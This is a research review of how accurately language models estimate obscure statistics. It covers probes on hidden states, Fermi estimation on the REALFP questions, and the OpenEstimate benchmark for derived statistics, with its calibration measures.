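Small open models seem to hold more information about obscure statistics than they give in their written answers. With a few dozen correct figures, researchers can often use a model's hidden states to make better estimates than the model writes. But the correct figures may explain part of the improvement. In research on factual questions, the size of a similar advantage also depended on how the researchers asked the model.

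### Counties, districts and companies

In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), three researchers at the Bank of England, compared the two kinds of estimate on published statistics. Their data cover 3,142 US counties, 401 German districts, 374 UK districts, 244 EU regions and 1,986 companies listed in the United States. For the counties, the main test had four steps:

1. They gave Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, an unfinished sentence such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and noted the number it wrote.
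2. They recorded the model's hidden state at the end of the sentence, in the 25th of its 32 layers.
3. They trained a linear probe to predict the true figure from the hidden state, using about four-fifths of the counties.
4. They tested the probe on the remaining counties, all of which were in other states, and rotated the groups until they had tested every county.

The split by state matters because neighbouring counties are often alike. A probe trained on half of Mississippi's counties might do well on the other half just by identifying the state. The method otherwise resembles the early probes of BERT, but the model is far more capable and the true figures come mostly from official statistics instead of web text.

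The score is the *rank correlation* between the estimates and the true figures. It is 1 if the estimates put the counties in exactly the right order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if the estimates reverse the true order.

| Statistic | Probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate, US counties | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Income per person, US counties | 0.73 | 0.61 |
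| Share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, US counties | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Government employees per 1,000 people, German districts | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Burglaries per 100,000 people, EU regions | 0.62 | −0.43 |

For familiar statistics such as population and unemployment, the written answers were slightly better than the probe's estimates. For less familiar ones, the written answers were usually much worse, while the probe's scores stayed at a similar level. The probe even ranked counties better by overdue mortgages than by unemployment. Exceptions include companies' price-to-book ratios, on which the written answers scored 0.39 and the probe 0.28.

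The two methods also made different kinds of error. The model wrote the exact population for many counties, especially large ones. For the other county statistics that Buckmann and colleagues plotted, it kept writing the same few values, while the probe's estimates were spread more evenly but were not exact. It looks as if the model recalls a figure when it can and otherwise writes a stock answer, although its hidden states contain enough information for a better estimate.

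Besides telling rich states from poor ones, the probe ranked the counties within most states that had at least 50 of them better than the written answers did, except when ranking them by population.

Buckmann and colleagues repeated the county and company tests on three other models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The written estimates and the probe's both tended to improve with model size, but the probe's improved more steadily. The probe's average lead in rank correlation was larger for the two smallest models, but it was still 0.16 for the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They did not test the largest open models of the time, and newer models may write much better estimates.

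Reasoning before answering did not consistently improve the written estimates. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for Qwen 2.5 32B, the ordinary model it was built from. When estimating the rate of overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, it put the national rate at 3% to 4% at one point and at 1.8% at another. But it did much better on the three county statistics that the ordinary model estimated worst, so reasoning may help most when a model has no figure to recall. Even so, a probe on the ordinary model's hidden states was more accurate than both models' written answers on most statistics.

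### What the correct figures add

The comparison is unequal, because the probe learns from correct figures while the model has none in its prompt. The probe learned from about 2,500 counties in the main test, but 50 examples were enough for it to beat the written answers on nearly every statistic. Buckmann and colleagues also tried putting five correct answers in the prompt. On average, this worked less well than the plain unfinished sentence, but they did not try putting 50 in the prompt.

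Correct figures can improve a score in ways that have little to do with hidden knowledge. The model tended to write higher burglary rates for EU regions where the true rates were lower. Anyone with a few correct figures could notice this and reverse the model's ranking, raising the score from −0.43 to 0.43 without looking inside the model.

A probe can also learn a connection that the model never made. Suppose a model's hidden states indicate how poor each county is but contain nothing about mortgages. A probe trained on the correct rates of overdue mortgages can learn that poorer counties have higher rates, and then estimate the rate in new counties fairly well. The probe would have learned the link between poverty and overdue mortgages from its own training examples, not from the model.

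Researchers have worried about what probes learn for themselves since before large chatbots existed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare a probe to a craftsperson, whose work depends on skill as well as materials. They proposed giving the probe a second task with arbitrary labels. If it does well on that too, it is good at memorising, and its success on the real task is weaker evidence about the model. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapted this idea to numbers by shuffling the true values among the places and training the probe again:

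$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the true values}}{\text{error on the shuffled values}}$$

A result of 0 means the probe does no better on the true values than on shuffled ones, and 1 means it makes no errors. This check would add little to the county results, because a probe can't memorise figures for states that weren't in its training data. It also wouldn't detect a probe that had learned a real link between poverty and mortgages.

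Another result from Buckmann and colleagues suggests that probes do learn such links. They trained some probes on hidden states from prompts that named a county or company but no statistic. For companies, these probes did as well on most statistics as probes trained on prompts that named the statistic. Nothing in the prompt asked for the company's return on assets, for example, so the model can't have been computing an estimate of it, and the probe must have used general information about the company. For counties and other regions, probes did better when the prompt named the statistic, so the model does seem to have computed something more specific there.

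Some of the information may come from the wording of the prompt. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined published probes by first measuring how well simple programs did from the input alone. For places in New York City, clues in the names, such as boroughs and numbers, accounted for much of the probe's score. The baseline in *World Properties without World Models* (2026) is a list of numbers for each name, which an older system learned from Wikipedia and which stays the same in every sentence. Either baseline would help show how much the county results depend on the language model itself.

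Buckmann and colleagues partly answered the objection about correct figures with a method that needs none for the statistic being estimated. They first trained a small neural network on the true values of the other statistics and had it estimate that statistic, but it usually did worse than the language model's written answers. They then added the written answers for that statistic to the training data, as if they were correct. After this change, the network's estimates were almost always better than the written answers, by 7.2 points of rank correlation on average.

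A network can be more accurate than the answers it learned from. If the model writes 2% for one county and 4% for another with a very similar hidden state, the network will tend to estimate about 3% for both. This averaging cancels out errors that vary at random between similar counties, but not an error that affects all of them.

This is fairly good evidence that the model could give better estimates than it writes down. It isn't conclusive, because the network also learned from the true values of the other statistics, such as income and unemployment, for the same counties. Training the network on the written answers alone would show how much those true values helped.

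Buckmann and colleagues also trained probes on correct figures for whole US states and tested them on counties, and did the same with larger and smaller areas in Germany and the EU. These probes were more accurate than the models' written answers on most statistics. But on population, the Llama probe did worse than random guessing, so the approach can fail badly even on a statistic that the model estimates well.

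### Order without level

Rank correlation measures only the order of the estimates. If three counties have 0.5%, 1% and 2% of their mortgages overdue, estimates of 5%, 10% and 20% get a perfect score, even though each is ten times too high. The results therefore don't show how large either method's log errors were. However, rank correlation does remove an unfair advantage that a probe could otherwise gain by learning the usual level of a statistic from a handful of correct figures.

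Rank correlation also falls when a model gives many counties the same answer, but usually not by much. If a model had an accurate estimate for every county but wrote one value for the top half and another for the bottom half, its rank correlation would still be 0.87. If it wrote one value for the bottom 90% and another for the top 10%, the correlation would fall to 0.52. So repeated answers alone can explain a very low score only if nearly all the counties share one answer.

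A single written number also leaves out the probabilities the model gave to other numbers. Suppose a model gives "2%" a probability of 95% and "3%" a probability of 5% for one county, and 55% and 45% for another. Its most likely answer is 2% for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 2.05% and 2.45%, which rank the second county higher.

Hidden states appear to contain such averages. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) had Llama 2 7B continue series of numbers and trained probes to predict what it would write. The probes found the right order of magnitude over 90% of the time. They also predicted the average of 100 answers more accurately than the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. Asking a model the same question many times and averaging its answers might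 therefore provide some of a probe's advantage without access to hidden states. Buckmann and colleagues did not test this.

The results are also only indirect evidence about unwritten quantities. Buckmann and colleagues describe statistics such as overdue mortgages as "less common", but they did not count how often training text states them. All the data came from public sources, so these figures are much closer to written quantities than the weight of a full kitchen bin is. The written answers might also have scored low for other reasons, such as confusion about what a statistic means.

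### Numbers already in the prompt

A model can also fail to use a number it has just read. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Yet probes on their hidden states at the end of the question identified the larger number 94% to 99% of the time.

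Other probes recovered the size of each number. For Mistral-7B, the median error was about 2.3% on artificial questions and 19% on numbers in scientific papers, or log errors of about 0.01 and 0.08. But the model had just read the right number in the text, so these results show how models represent numerals, not how well they estimate quantities they haven't been given as numbers.

The 2.3% figure also depends on the narrow format of the questions. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals did much worse on numbers in scientific notation, and vice versa. Even a probe trained on both did not reliably identify the larger of two numbers within about 15% of each other. The probes trained directly on comparisons did better on such pairs.

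As with the county statistics, the probes had learned from correct answers, whereas the models saw only one worked example. Two of the models almost always chose the second number, whatever the numbers were. Fine-tuning the seven models on correct answers to these comparisons raised their average accuracy in writing from 57% to 92%, which closed most of the gap with the probes' average of 96%.

When the training also rewarded the models for hidden states that let a probe identify the answer, average accuracy rose to 95%. This suggests a clearer internal comparison helps a model write the right answer, although one of the seven models did slightly worse. GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model, answered 94% of the questions correctly without fine-tuning, so the problem may be much smaller in larger models.

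### Facts that a probe can't learn from examples

Some tests use facts that a probe could not have worked out from its training examples. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) asked three open models roughly 1,700 questions each, such as who wrote a certain book or which company made a certain product. Learning who wrote one book doesn't help a probe work out who wrote another.

For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then scored every answer in several ways. Some scores came from the model's output, such as the probability of the answer or the probability that the model would call it correct when asked. Another came from a linear probe on the hidden state, trained on other questions. They defined a model's knowledge of a fact, according to a given score, as

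$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

Because K compares answers to the same question, a probe can't raise it just by detecting which questions are easy. On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best score based on output. The difference was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

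This is better evidence of hidden knowledge than the county results, but letting the probe choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. How the model was asked also made a large difference. Having it judge whether each answer was correct always worked better than using the probability that it would write the answer, and for Llama this closed much of the gap with the probe.

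The way a model is prompted may affect its estimates of quantities too. Buckmann and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt, but a model might do better if it chose among ranges or saw many correct figures first. Until someone tests such prompts, it is hard to tell how much of the probe's lead over the written answers comes from knowledge the model leaves out of them and how much from a poor choice of prompt.

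Hidden states are also limited as a guide to whether a particular answer is wrong. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes on a different model's hidden states usually did about as well as probes on the model's own, probably because models tend to get the same questions right. On factual questions that only one of the two models got right, probes on the model's own hidden states did about 5% better, but they had no advantage on mathematics.

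Other work finds similarly small benefits. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about three percentage points over predictions from features of the prompt. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) found a clear improvement over the model's output probabilities in only two of eight comparisons.

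Errors that come from recalling the wrong thing may be especially hard to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something rather than whether the answer is true. So if a model is asked for the weight of a kitchen bin and gives that of a wheelie bin, its hidden states may look much as they would for a correct answer.

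## Can a model work out an unwritten quantity step by step?

A language model can often work out an unwritten quantity by combining quantities that people do write down. On a set of 557 questions of this kind, a leading model in 2026 came within about a factor of six of the reference answer half the time. But the method needs a good figure at every step, and models sometimes do worse with it than with a direct guess.

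### Multiplying guesses

Fermi estimation replaces a quantity that is hard to guess with several that are easier to guess, then combines them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was famous for making good estimates from very little data.

A Fermi estimate can depend on an unwritten quantity, as long as that quantity is easier to guess than the one being estimated. For example, an average household in Victoria, Australia, throws out 9.7 kg of garbage each week. If a household fills its kitchen bin twice a week, a full bin contains about 4.9 kg. Of the two numbers used here, only the 9.7 kg is likely to be written down, but most people could guess how often a household fills its bin to within a factor of two.

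The errors in the factors combine in a simple way. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so the log errors also add up, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the errors are independent and have standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ on a log scale, the standard deviation of the result is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_3^2}$$

Suppose a model multiplies its guesses at three factors, and the error in each guess has a standard deviation of 0.2 in log10 units. If the errors follow a bell curve, 90% of the guesses at each one are within a factor of 2.1 of the truth. The error in the product has a standard deviation of √(3 × 0.2²), or 0.35, so 90% of the final estimates are within a factor of 3.7 of the truth.

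This is better than a direct guess with a standard deviation of 0.5, for which the 90% range is a factor of 6.6 in either direction, but slightly worse than a direct guess with a standard deviation of 0.3.

The errors may also not cancel. Someone who pictures a building as too small will probably underestimate its length, width and height. If all three errors were always the same, the standard deviation would be 0.6 and the 90% range would grow to a factor of 9.7. If one factor is a hundred times too large, the answer will usually be far too large even if the others are accurate.

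### The REALFP questions

In *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021) collected 928 Fermi questions from websites, quizzes and competitions. Their dataset, REALFP, includes questions such as how many jelly beans fill a bucket and how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment.

Expert annotators added a worked solution to each question. One question is how many litres of water a school uses each week. The solution multiplies 7 days by 18 litres per student per day and by 516 students, which gives 65,016 litres. But the question doesn't name a school. A model that assumed 1,000 students would lose almost a tenth of the credit without making a mistake.

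The scoring follows the rules of American science competitions. It depends only on the log error, the number of orders of magnitude between the model's answer and the reference answer:

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{log error}}{3}\right)$$

An exact answer scores 1, an answer ten times too high or too low scores 0.67, and an answer off by a factor of 1,000 or more scores 0.

Most of the answers are probably unwritten quantities, since few people have a reason to write down the number of jelly beans in a bucket. However, Kalyan and colleagues did not count how often text gives each answer, and REALFP has no matching set of written quantities. The scores therefore measure how accurately models estimate quantities like these, but not whether they would do better if text stated the answers. REALFP has also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on some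 of its solutions. Testing models on statistics newly computed for random subgroups would avoid that problem.

### From 2021 to 2026

The first results were poor. Kalyan and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Google's T5, which scored an average of 0.21, slightly below the 0.22 earned by answering 1,000 to every question. A small network that predicted the answer from BERT's representation of the question did best, but its score of 0.32 still means an average error of about two orders of magnitude.

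T5 did even worse when it wrote out a solution for a program to calculate, scoring at most 0.04. When the researchers supplied the relevant facts, the written solutions scored 0.36, compared with only 0.18 for T5's direct answers. This suggests that T5 could sometimes choose the right calculation but could rarely supply the figures it needed.

To estimate how many jelly beans fit in a bucket, T5 correctly divided the volume of the bucket by the volume of a bean, but its bucket was 134 times too small and its beans were four times too big. Both errors reduced the answer, which came out as 10 beans instead of about 5,600. A good score on a single question is also weak evidence of good reasoning. To estimate the number of people in the air over Europe, T5 multiplied 10,000 people in the air by "10 stations in Europe". The result, 100,000, scored 0.98 because it happened to be close to the reference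 answer of 85,090.

Later models did much better. Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, tested three models with prompts of varying detail. Sentinel is a group building its own test of Fermi estimation. In May 2026, its *REALFP* reported the score of an unnamed leading model, which had to show its reasoning and give one number.

| Who answered | Year of test | Average score |
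|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | 2021 | 0.21 |
| The answer "1,000" every time | 2021 | 0.22 |
| Small network using BERT | 2021 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2025 | 0.40 to 0.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2025 | 0.44 to 0.47 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2025 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Unnamed leading model | 2026 | 0.61 |

The median score in Sentinel's test was 0.737, which corresponds to a log error of 3 × (1 − 0.737), or 0.79. Half of the answers were therefore off by less than a factor of about six. The average score, 0.606, is lower than the median because some answers were off by several orders of magnitude.

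Some of the low scores are due to errors in the reference answers. Sentinel warns of such errors, including one in a physics question that the annotator solved with the wrong formula. Kalyan and colleagues also acknowledge that their annotators' figures are not always accurate.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, estimated how much this matters. They gave 529 of the REALFP questions to 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They found 29 questions on which the models roughly agreed with each other but differed from the reference answer by a factor of at least 30. They could independently check the true value for four of these, and the models were right each time. Most of the others were poorly defined.

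Removing all 29 lowered the median log error only from 1.86 to 1.78, so bad reference answers seem to explain little of the error. But the check could not detect smaller mistakes in the reference answers, or mistakes on questions where the models disagreed.

Liu and colleagues came closest to comparing written and unwritten quantities. They had GPT-3.5 sort the questions into 252 "standard" ones, such as what fraction of the sun's energy the Earth intercepts, and 304 "specific" ones, such as how many golf balls it would take to make the oceans cover all land. They expected models to do worse on the specific questions, partly because training text would contain less consistent information about them. All three models scored lower on the specific questions, by 0.04 to 0.15 points.

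This only weakly supports the hypothesis about unwritten quantities. GPT-3.5 sorted the questions by whether they were clear, neutral and concise, not by how often text states the figures, so vague wording could explain the difference. The results also seem to contain a mistake, because with the simplest prompt GPT-4 scored 0.466 on all the questions together, which is lower than its score on either group.

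### More steps and smaller answers

In Sentinel's test, the average score barely changed with the number of steps a question needed. It was 0.608 for questions whose reference solution has at most two steps, 0.599 for three or four steps, and 0.602 for five or more. If errors built up with each step, questions that need more steps should have lower scores.

One possible reason is that most of the error comes from a single bad factor or an ambiguous question, either of which can occur as easily in a short solution as in a long one. The model may also have used a different number of steps from the reference solution. Only 49 questions had five or more steps, so a true difference of nearly 0.1 could have gone unnoticed.

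The size of the answer mattered much more:

| Reference answer | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 53 | 0.391 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 156 | 0.671 |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 146 | 0.659 |
| 1 million to 1 billion | 97 | 0.618 |
| Above 1 billion | 105 | 0.530 |

Units may partly explain the low scores on answers below one. REALFP converts its answers to standard scientific units, so half a litre becomes 0.0005 cubic metres. A model that answered correctly in litres would score zero if nobody converted its answer.

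Models also tend to avoid extreme answers. Each of the 15 models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested overestimated quantities below a million on average and underestimated those above a billion. When the true answer was 1,000 times larger, the typical model's estimate was only about 80 times larger. If Sentinel's model does the same, this could help explain its low scores on both very small and very large quantities.

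This tendency isn't necessarily a fault. Anyone who is unsure of a quantity should guess closer to the middle of the plausible sizes, and will then overestimate the smallest quantities and underestimate the largest. When Fortuna and Bertalanič used known answers to find the best simple correction, it moved the models' estimates closer together rather than further apart.

### A year's concrete in the Grand Canyon

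One of the 29 questions in Sentinel's (2026) test shows how a single factor can spoil an estimate. The question was what fraction of the Grand Canyon the world's annual concrete production would fill.

The reference answer starts from cement, the powder that binds concrete together:

1. The world produces 4.0 to 4.2 billion tonnes of cement a year, according to the US Geological Survey.
2. A cubic metre of concrete contains 300 to 400 kg of cement, so that much cement makes about 11.7 billion cubic metres of concrete.
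3. The Grand Canyon has a volume of 4.17 trillion cubic metres, according to the US National Park Service. Dividing gives a fraction of about 0.0028, or 0.28%.

An unnamed model instead estimated the mass of concrete directly, at 2.5 to 7 billion tonnes a year, and divided by a density of 2.4 tonnes per cubic metre to get a volume. For the canyon, it multiplied length, width and depth, then reduced the result to allow for the sloping sides. For each of the model's ranges, the table shows the midpoint on a log scale.

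| | Reference | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete per year, by mass | 28 billion tonnes | 4.2 billion tonnes |
| Concrete per year, by volume | 11.7 billion m³ | 1.7 billion m³ |
| Volume of the canyon | 4,170 km³ | 3,760 km³ |
| Fraction filled | 0.0028 | 0.00046 |

The model's answer is about a sixth of the correct figure. Its estimate of the canyon's volume is only 10% below the official figure, so nearly all of the error comes from its estimate for the concrete.

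The model's estimate for concrete, 4.2 billion tonnes, was 6.7 times too low and almost exactly matches the published figure for cement. The model wrote that it had "seen estimates" of 4 to 5 billion tonnes for concrete. Cement makes up about a seventh of the weight of concrete, so confusing the two would make an estimate about seven times too low.

The most likely explanation is that the model gave the figure for cement because text states it more often than the figure for concrete. Government agencies publish cement production every year. But this is an interpretation of one answer, and Sentinel did not count how often text gives either figure. The model may instead have learned the wrong number from pages that use "cement" and "concrete" interchangeably.

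The model tried to check its figure by adding estimates of 2 to 3 billion tonnes for China and another 2 to 3 billion for the rest of the world, which gave a similar total. If those estimates also came from training text about cement, the check could not have revealed the mistake. A calculation based on a different kind of fact, such as the amount of cement in a cubic metre of concrete, would have been a better test.

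The reference answer is also an estimate, because it assumes that all cement goes into concrete. Builders use some of it in mortar, so the true fraction is probably a little below 0.0028. This correction is far too small to explain a factor of six.

The model's final range was roughly 0.0002 to 0.0009, which does not include the reference answer. It combined the uncertainties in its factors correctly, but its range for concrete was in the wrong place, so the final range was too.

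### When a direct guess is better

The main results from Fortuna and Bertalanič provide little evidence about step-by-step estimation. They turned off the models' reasoning modes and asked for the final number before the explanation, so a model had to answer before writing down any factors. Under these conditions, only 12% to 34% of the answers were within a factor of about three of the reference, depending on the model.

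In one experiment, Fortuna and Bertalanič had a group of five models first list the factors to multiply or divide, which a calculator then combined. This made the estimates worse, raising the share that were off by more than 100 times from 51.5% to 66.9%. Since the calculator did the arithmetic, they blame the choice of factors. They suggest that multiplying several wrong factors together can produce a much larger error than a single wrong guess.

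The format did not allow brackets, which may have made the results worse. A model that needed to divide by the product of two numbers could easily have written an expression that divided by one and multiplied by the other. The tests also used open models that were not allowed to reason at length, so the results may not apply to leading models in 2026.

The errors grew further when the researchers also gave the models a list of constants, such as the world's population and the density of water. The list was the same for every question, so it seldom contained the figure a model was missing. Looking up the figures for each question might work better, but the researchers did not test this.

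People also do worse with Fermi estimation on some questions. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested 280 people on ten questions whose answers came from almanacs and fact books. Some people guessed each answer directly. Others estimated the inputs to a calculation the researchers had chosen. The table shows the typical factor by which people were wrong on five of the questions.

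| Question (for the United States) | True answer | Direct guess | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

Working step by step gave better estimates for five of the six questions with answers in the millions or billions, but worse estimates for three of the four with smaller answers. It worked badly on the question about Argentine immigrants because people disagreed about each factor as much as about the total, so splitting the question only gave them more chances to be wrong.

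All of these answers were in print, so the experiment tested numbers that people find hard to imagine rather than numbers missing from text. It suggests that someone who takes out the rubbish every week should guess the weight of a full kitchen bin directly. A model has never lifted one, so it may gain more from working out the weight from the bin's volume and contents. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on everyday quantities like this.

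### Marbles in a cup

In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on quantities that people rarely write down. They asked how many marbles, M&Ms or US quarters would fill each of five small containers, such as a measuring cup or a mint tin. They filled each container three times and took the median count as the true answer. These answers ranged from 13 to 382.

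They asked 230 students the 15 questions and used only the answers of those who knew both the object and the container well. They also asked ten models from 2023 and 2024 to think step by step, and took the median of 30 answers from each model. They measured error as the difference between the estimate and the true count, divided by the true count.

The median of the students' answers had an average error of 0.57. Two models with 70 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, both scored slightly better at 0.49, though the difference could easily be chance. GPT-4 scored 1.00 and the weakest model 26.6. This measure penalizes low guesses lightly, so answering zero for every container would also score 1.00, the same as GPT-4.

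Single answers from the models were much less reliable. When the models always chose the most likely next token, none had an average error below 1.04, and most were off by far more. Chuang and colleagues did not report how accurate individual students were, so it isn't clear whether one person would be more accurate than one answer from a model.

The worst errors often came from getting easily checked facts wrong. Asked how many marbles fill a one-cup measure, Mixtral 8x7B gave 30 answers ranging from 0 to 73,384. The largest came from a calculation that used 3,844 cubic inches as the cup's volume. A US cup holds about 14.4, so that error alone made the answer more than 260 times too large. The median answer was 81, quite close to the true count of 62.

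Taking the median works well when a model's answers scatter around the truth, as they did here, but helps much less when the model makes the same mistake every time. On REALFP, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. Their models gave less varied answers, partly because they used a setting that makes unlikely tokens rarer.

Different models also tended to be wrong about the same questions and in the same direction. After allowing for their shared tendency to avoid extreme answers, the correlation between two models' errors was still 0.60 to 0.69. Models would show this pattern if they had all learned a misleading figure from similar text, such as the figure for cement in place of concrete, or if they had all read the same badly worded question.

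## How good are estimates of statistics that were probably never published?

Language models' estimates of unpublished statistics are about as accurate as the average of five randomly chosen records. However, no known study tests the same models on similar published statistics, so their errors may not be due to the lack of published figures.

The main evidence comes from *OpenEstimate*, a test that Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) built for this purpose. They computed most of its answers from raw data, so these answers are unlikely to appear in models' training data, unlike the answers to the Fermi questions.

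### Computing a figure that nobody has printed

OpenEstimate uses three datasets: salaries from the job site Glassdoor, company funding from PitchBook, and NHANES, a US government health survey. A program created each statistic in four steps:

1. It took a quantity, such as body weight, and picked up to three conditions at random. For example, the person has diabetes, takes medication for depression and has cholesterol above a certain level.
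2. It kept only the records that met the conditions, and started again if there were too few.
3. It computed the average of those records.
4. It discarded the result if it was within 5% of the average for the whole dataset, or within one standard error of it (the typical error from sampling).

The result is a *derived statistic*. The share of Americans with diabetes often appears in print, but hardly anyone has a reason to print the average weight of the group in step 1. The table breaks down the 178 statistics.

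| Conditions | Salaries | Companies | Health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 14 | 19 |
| One | 16 | 17 | 20 | 53 |
| Two | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Three | 6 | 20 | 20 | 46 |

People have no everyday experience of derived statistics, unlike the weight of a full kitchen bin. The benchmark tests whether a model can estimate a quantity without a published figure, but not whether it has learned what most adults know.

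Step 4 ensures only that the conditions make at least a small difference. If the average adult weighs 82 kg, a group that averages 87 kg passes, and a model that answered 82 kg for every group would be only 6% off for that group. Some of the differences may also be due to chance. If a small group doesn't really differ from everyone else, its sample average will still be more than one standard error from the overall average about a third of the time. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that their true values contain some sampling error.

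### Scoring a distribution

Models answer with a probability distribution rather than a single number. For most quantities, they give the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve. For example, a mean of 82 kg and a standard deviation of 4 kg imply a 90% range of about 75 to 89 kg. For proportions, such as disease rates, they give the two parameters of a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. Models are explicitly told that the spread should express doubt about the group's average, not how much its members differ.

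The benchmark compares each guess with a simple alternative, which is to draw five records from the group and average them. The *error ratio* is the model's average error divided by the average error of this baseline, so a ratio below 1 means that the model is more accurate. Suppose a model is off by 4 kg on a weight and by 20 units on a cholesterol level, while five records are off by 7 and 14:

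$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{4 + 20}{7 + 14} = 1.14$$

The model beat the baseline on one statistic and lost on the other, but its ratio is above 1 because cholesterol has the larger numbers. The *win rate*, the share of statistics on which the model is closer to the truth than the baseline, isn't skewed by larger numbers, but it doesn't measure how large the errors are.

Neither measure takes account of the model's stated uncertainty. The *continuous ranked probability score* does:

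$$\text{CRPS} = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|$$

Here y is the true value, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the model's distribution. Lower scores are better. The first term is the average distance between the draws and the truth, and the second lowers the score when the draws are more spread out. If the model gives a single number, the score is the size of its error. The table shows the scores for a guess of 82 kg when the truth is 90 kg.

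| Standard deviation | Score (kg) |
|---|---|
| 0 kg (a single number) | 8.0 |
| 2 kg | 6.9 |
| 8 kg | 4.8 |
| 30 kg | 7.9 |

A model scores best when its stated uncertainty matches the size of its error. Like the Winkler score for ranges, this score penalizes both overconfidence and excessive caution.

### Worth about five records

Renda and colleagues report win rates for o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. It beat the average of five records for 37.0% of the salary statistics, 50.8% of the company statistics and 74.3% of the health statistics. An earlier version of their paper has slightly different rates for five records, and also shows what happens with more:

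| Records averaged | Salaries | Companies | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.1% | 60.0% | 69.9% |
| 10 | 26.1% | 50.0% | 54.8% |
| 20 | 17.4% | 48.3% | 45.2% |
| 30 | 8.7% | 38.3% | 35.6% |

Each domain has so few statistics that any of these rates could easily be off by ten percentage points. Still, o4-mini's guesses were clearly less accurate than the average of 30 records, a very small survey.

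The models looked worse when judged by average error than by win rate. Most had average errors no better than those of estimates from five records, and some did much worse, probably because a few very bad guesses can outweigh many good ones. Renda and colleagues dropped Llama 3.1 8B from the comparison because mistakes about units had made its average error orders of magnitude larger than the others'.

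The models also tended to guess too high. If a model's distributions are calibrated, a quarter of the true values should fall in the lowest quarter of their distributions, but for every model the share was larger. For companies, too many true values also fell in the highest quarter, which means the distributions were too narrow.

Even the best models were overconfident. For salaries and health, just over 80% of the true values lay within two standard deviations of the models' guesses, when about 95% should have. For companies, it took three standard deviations to reach 80%.

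A model that is generally overconfident can still be less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. Models tended to state more uncertainty about the health statistics on which they made larger errors, but they did not reliably do so for statistics about salaries or companies. *OpenEstimate* calls the relationship between accuracy and confidence "weak across the board" in its final abstract.

Renda and colleagues found that accuracy changed little when they varied the system prompt (the general instructions that come before a question), the reasoning effort of o4-mini, or the temperature of GPT-4o, which controls how random its answers are. Asking GPT-4o for percentiles instead of a mean and a standard deviation did improve its calibration, because it increased the model's stated uncertainty.

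### Newer models

There seem to be no OpenEstimate results for models released in 2026. The closest later study, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its 400 questions come from the same health survey, Glassdoor, a personality dataset and a collection of national health statistics.

The median error was about 16% to 21% for Gemini 3 Pro, depending on the setting, and 23% for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the smaller models had far larger median errors, including around 90% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Errors that large may partly come from confusing units, since a model that writes 0.3 when the answer is 30% is off by 99%. Gemini's 16% understates its error, because at that setting it gave no valid answer to about a fifth of the questions, and the ones it answered tended to be easier.

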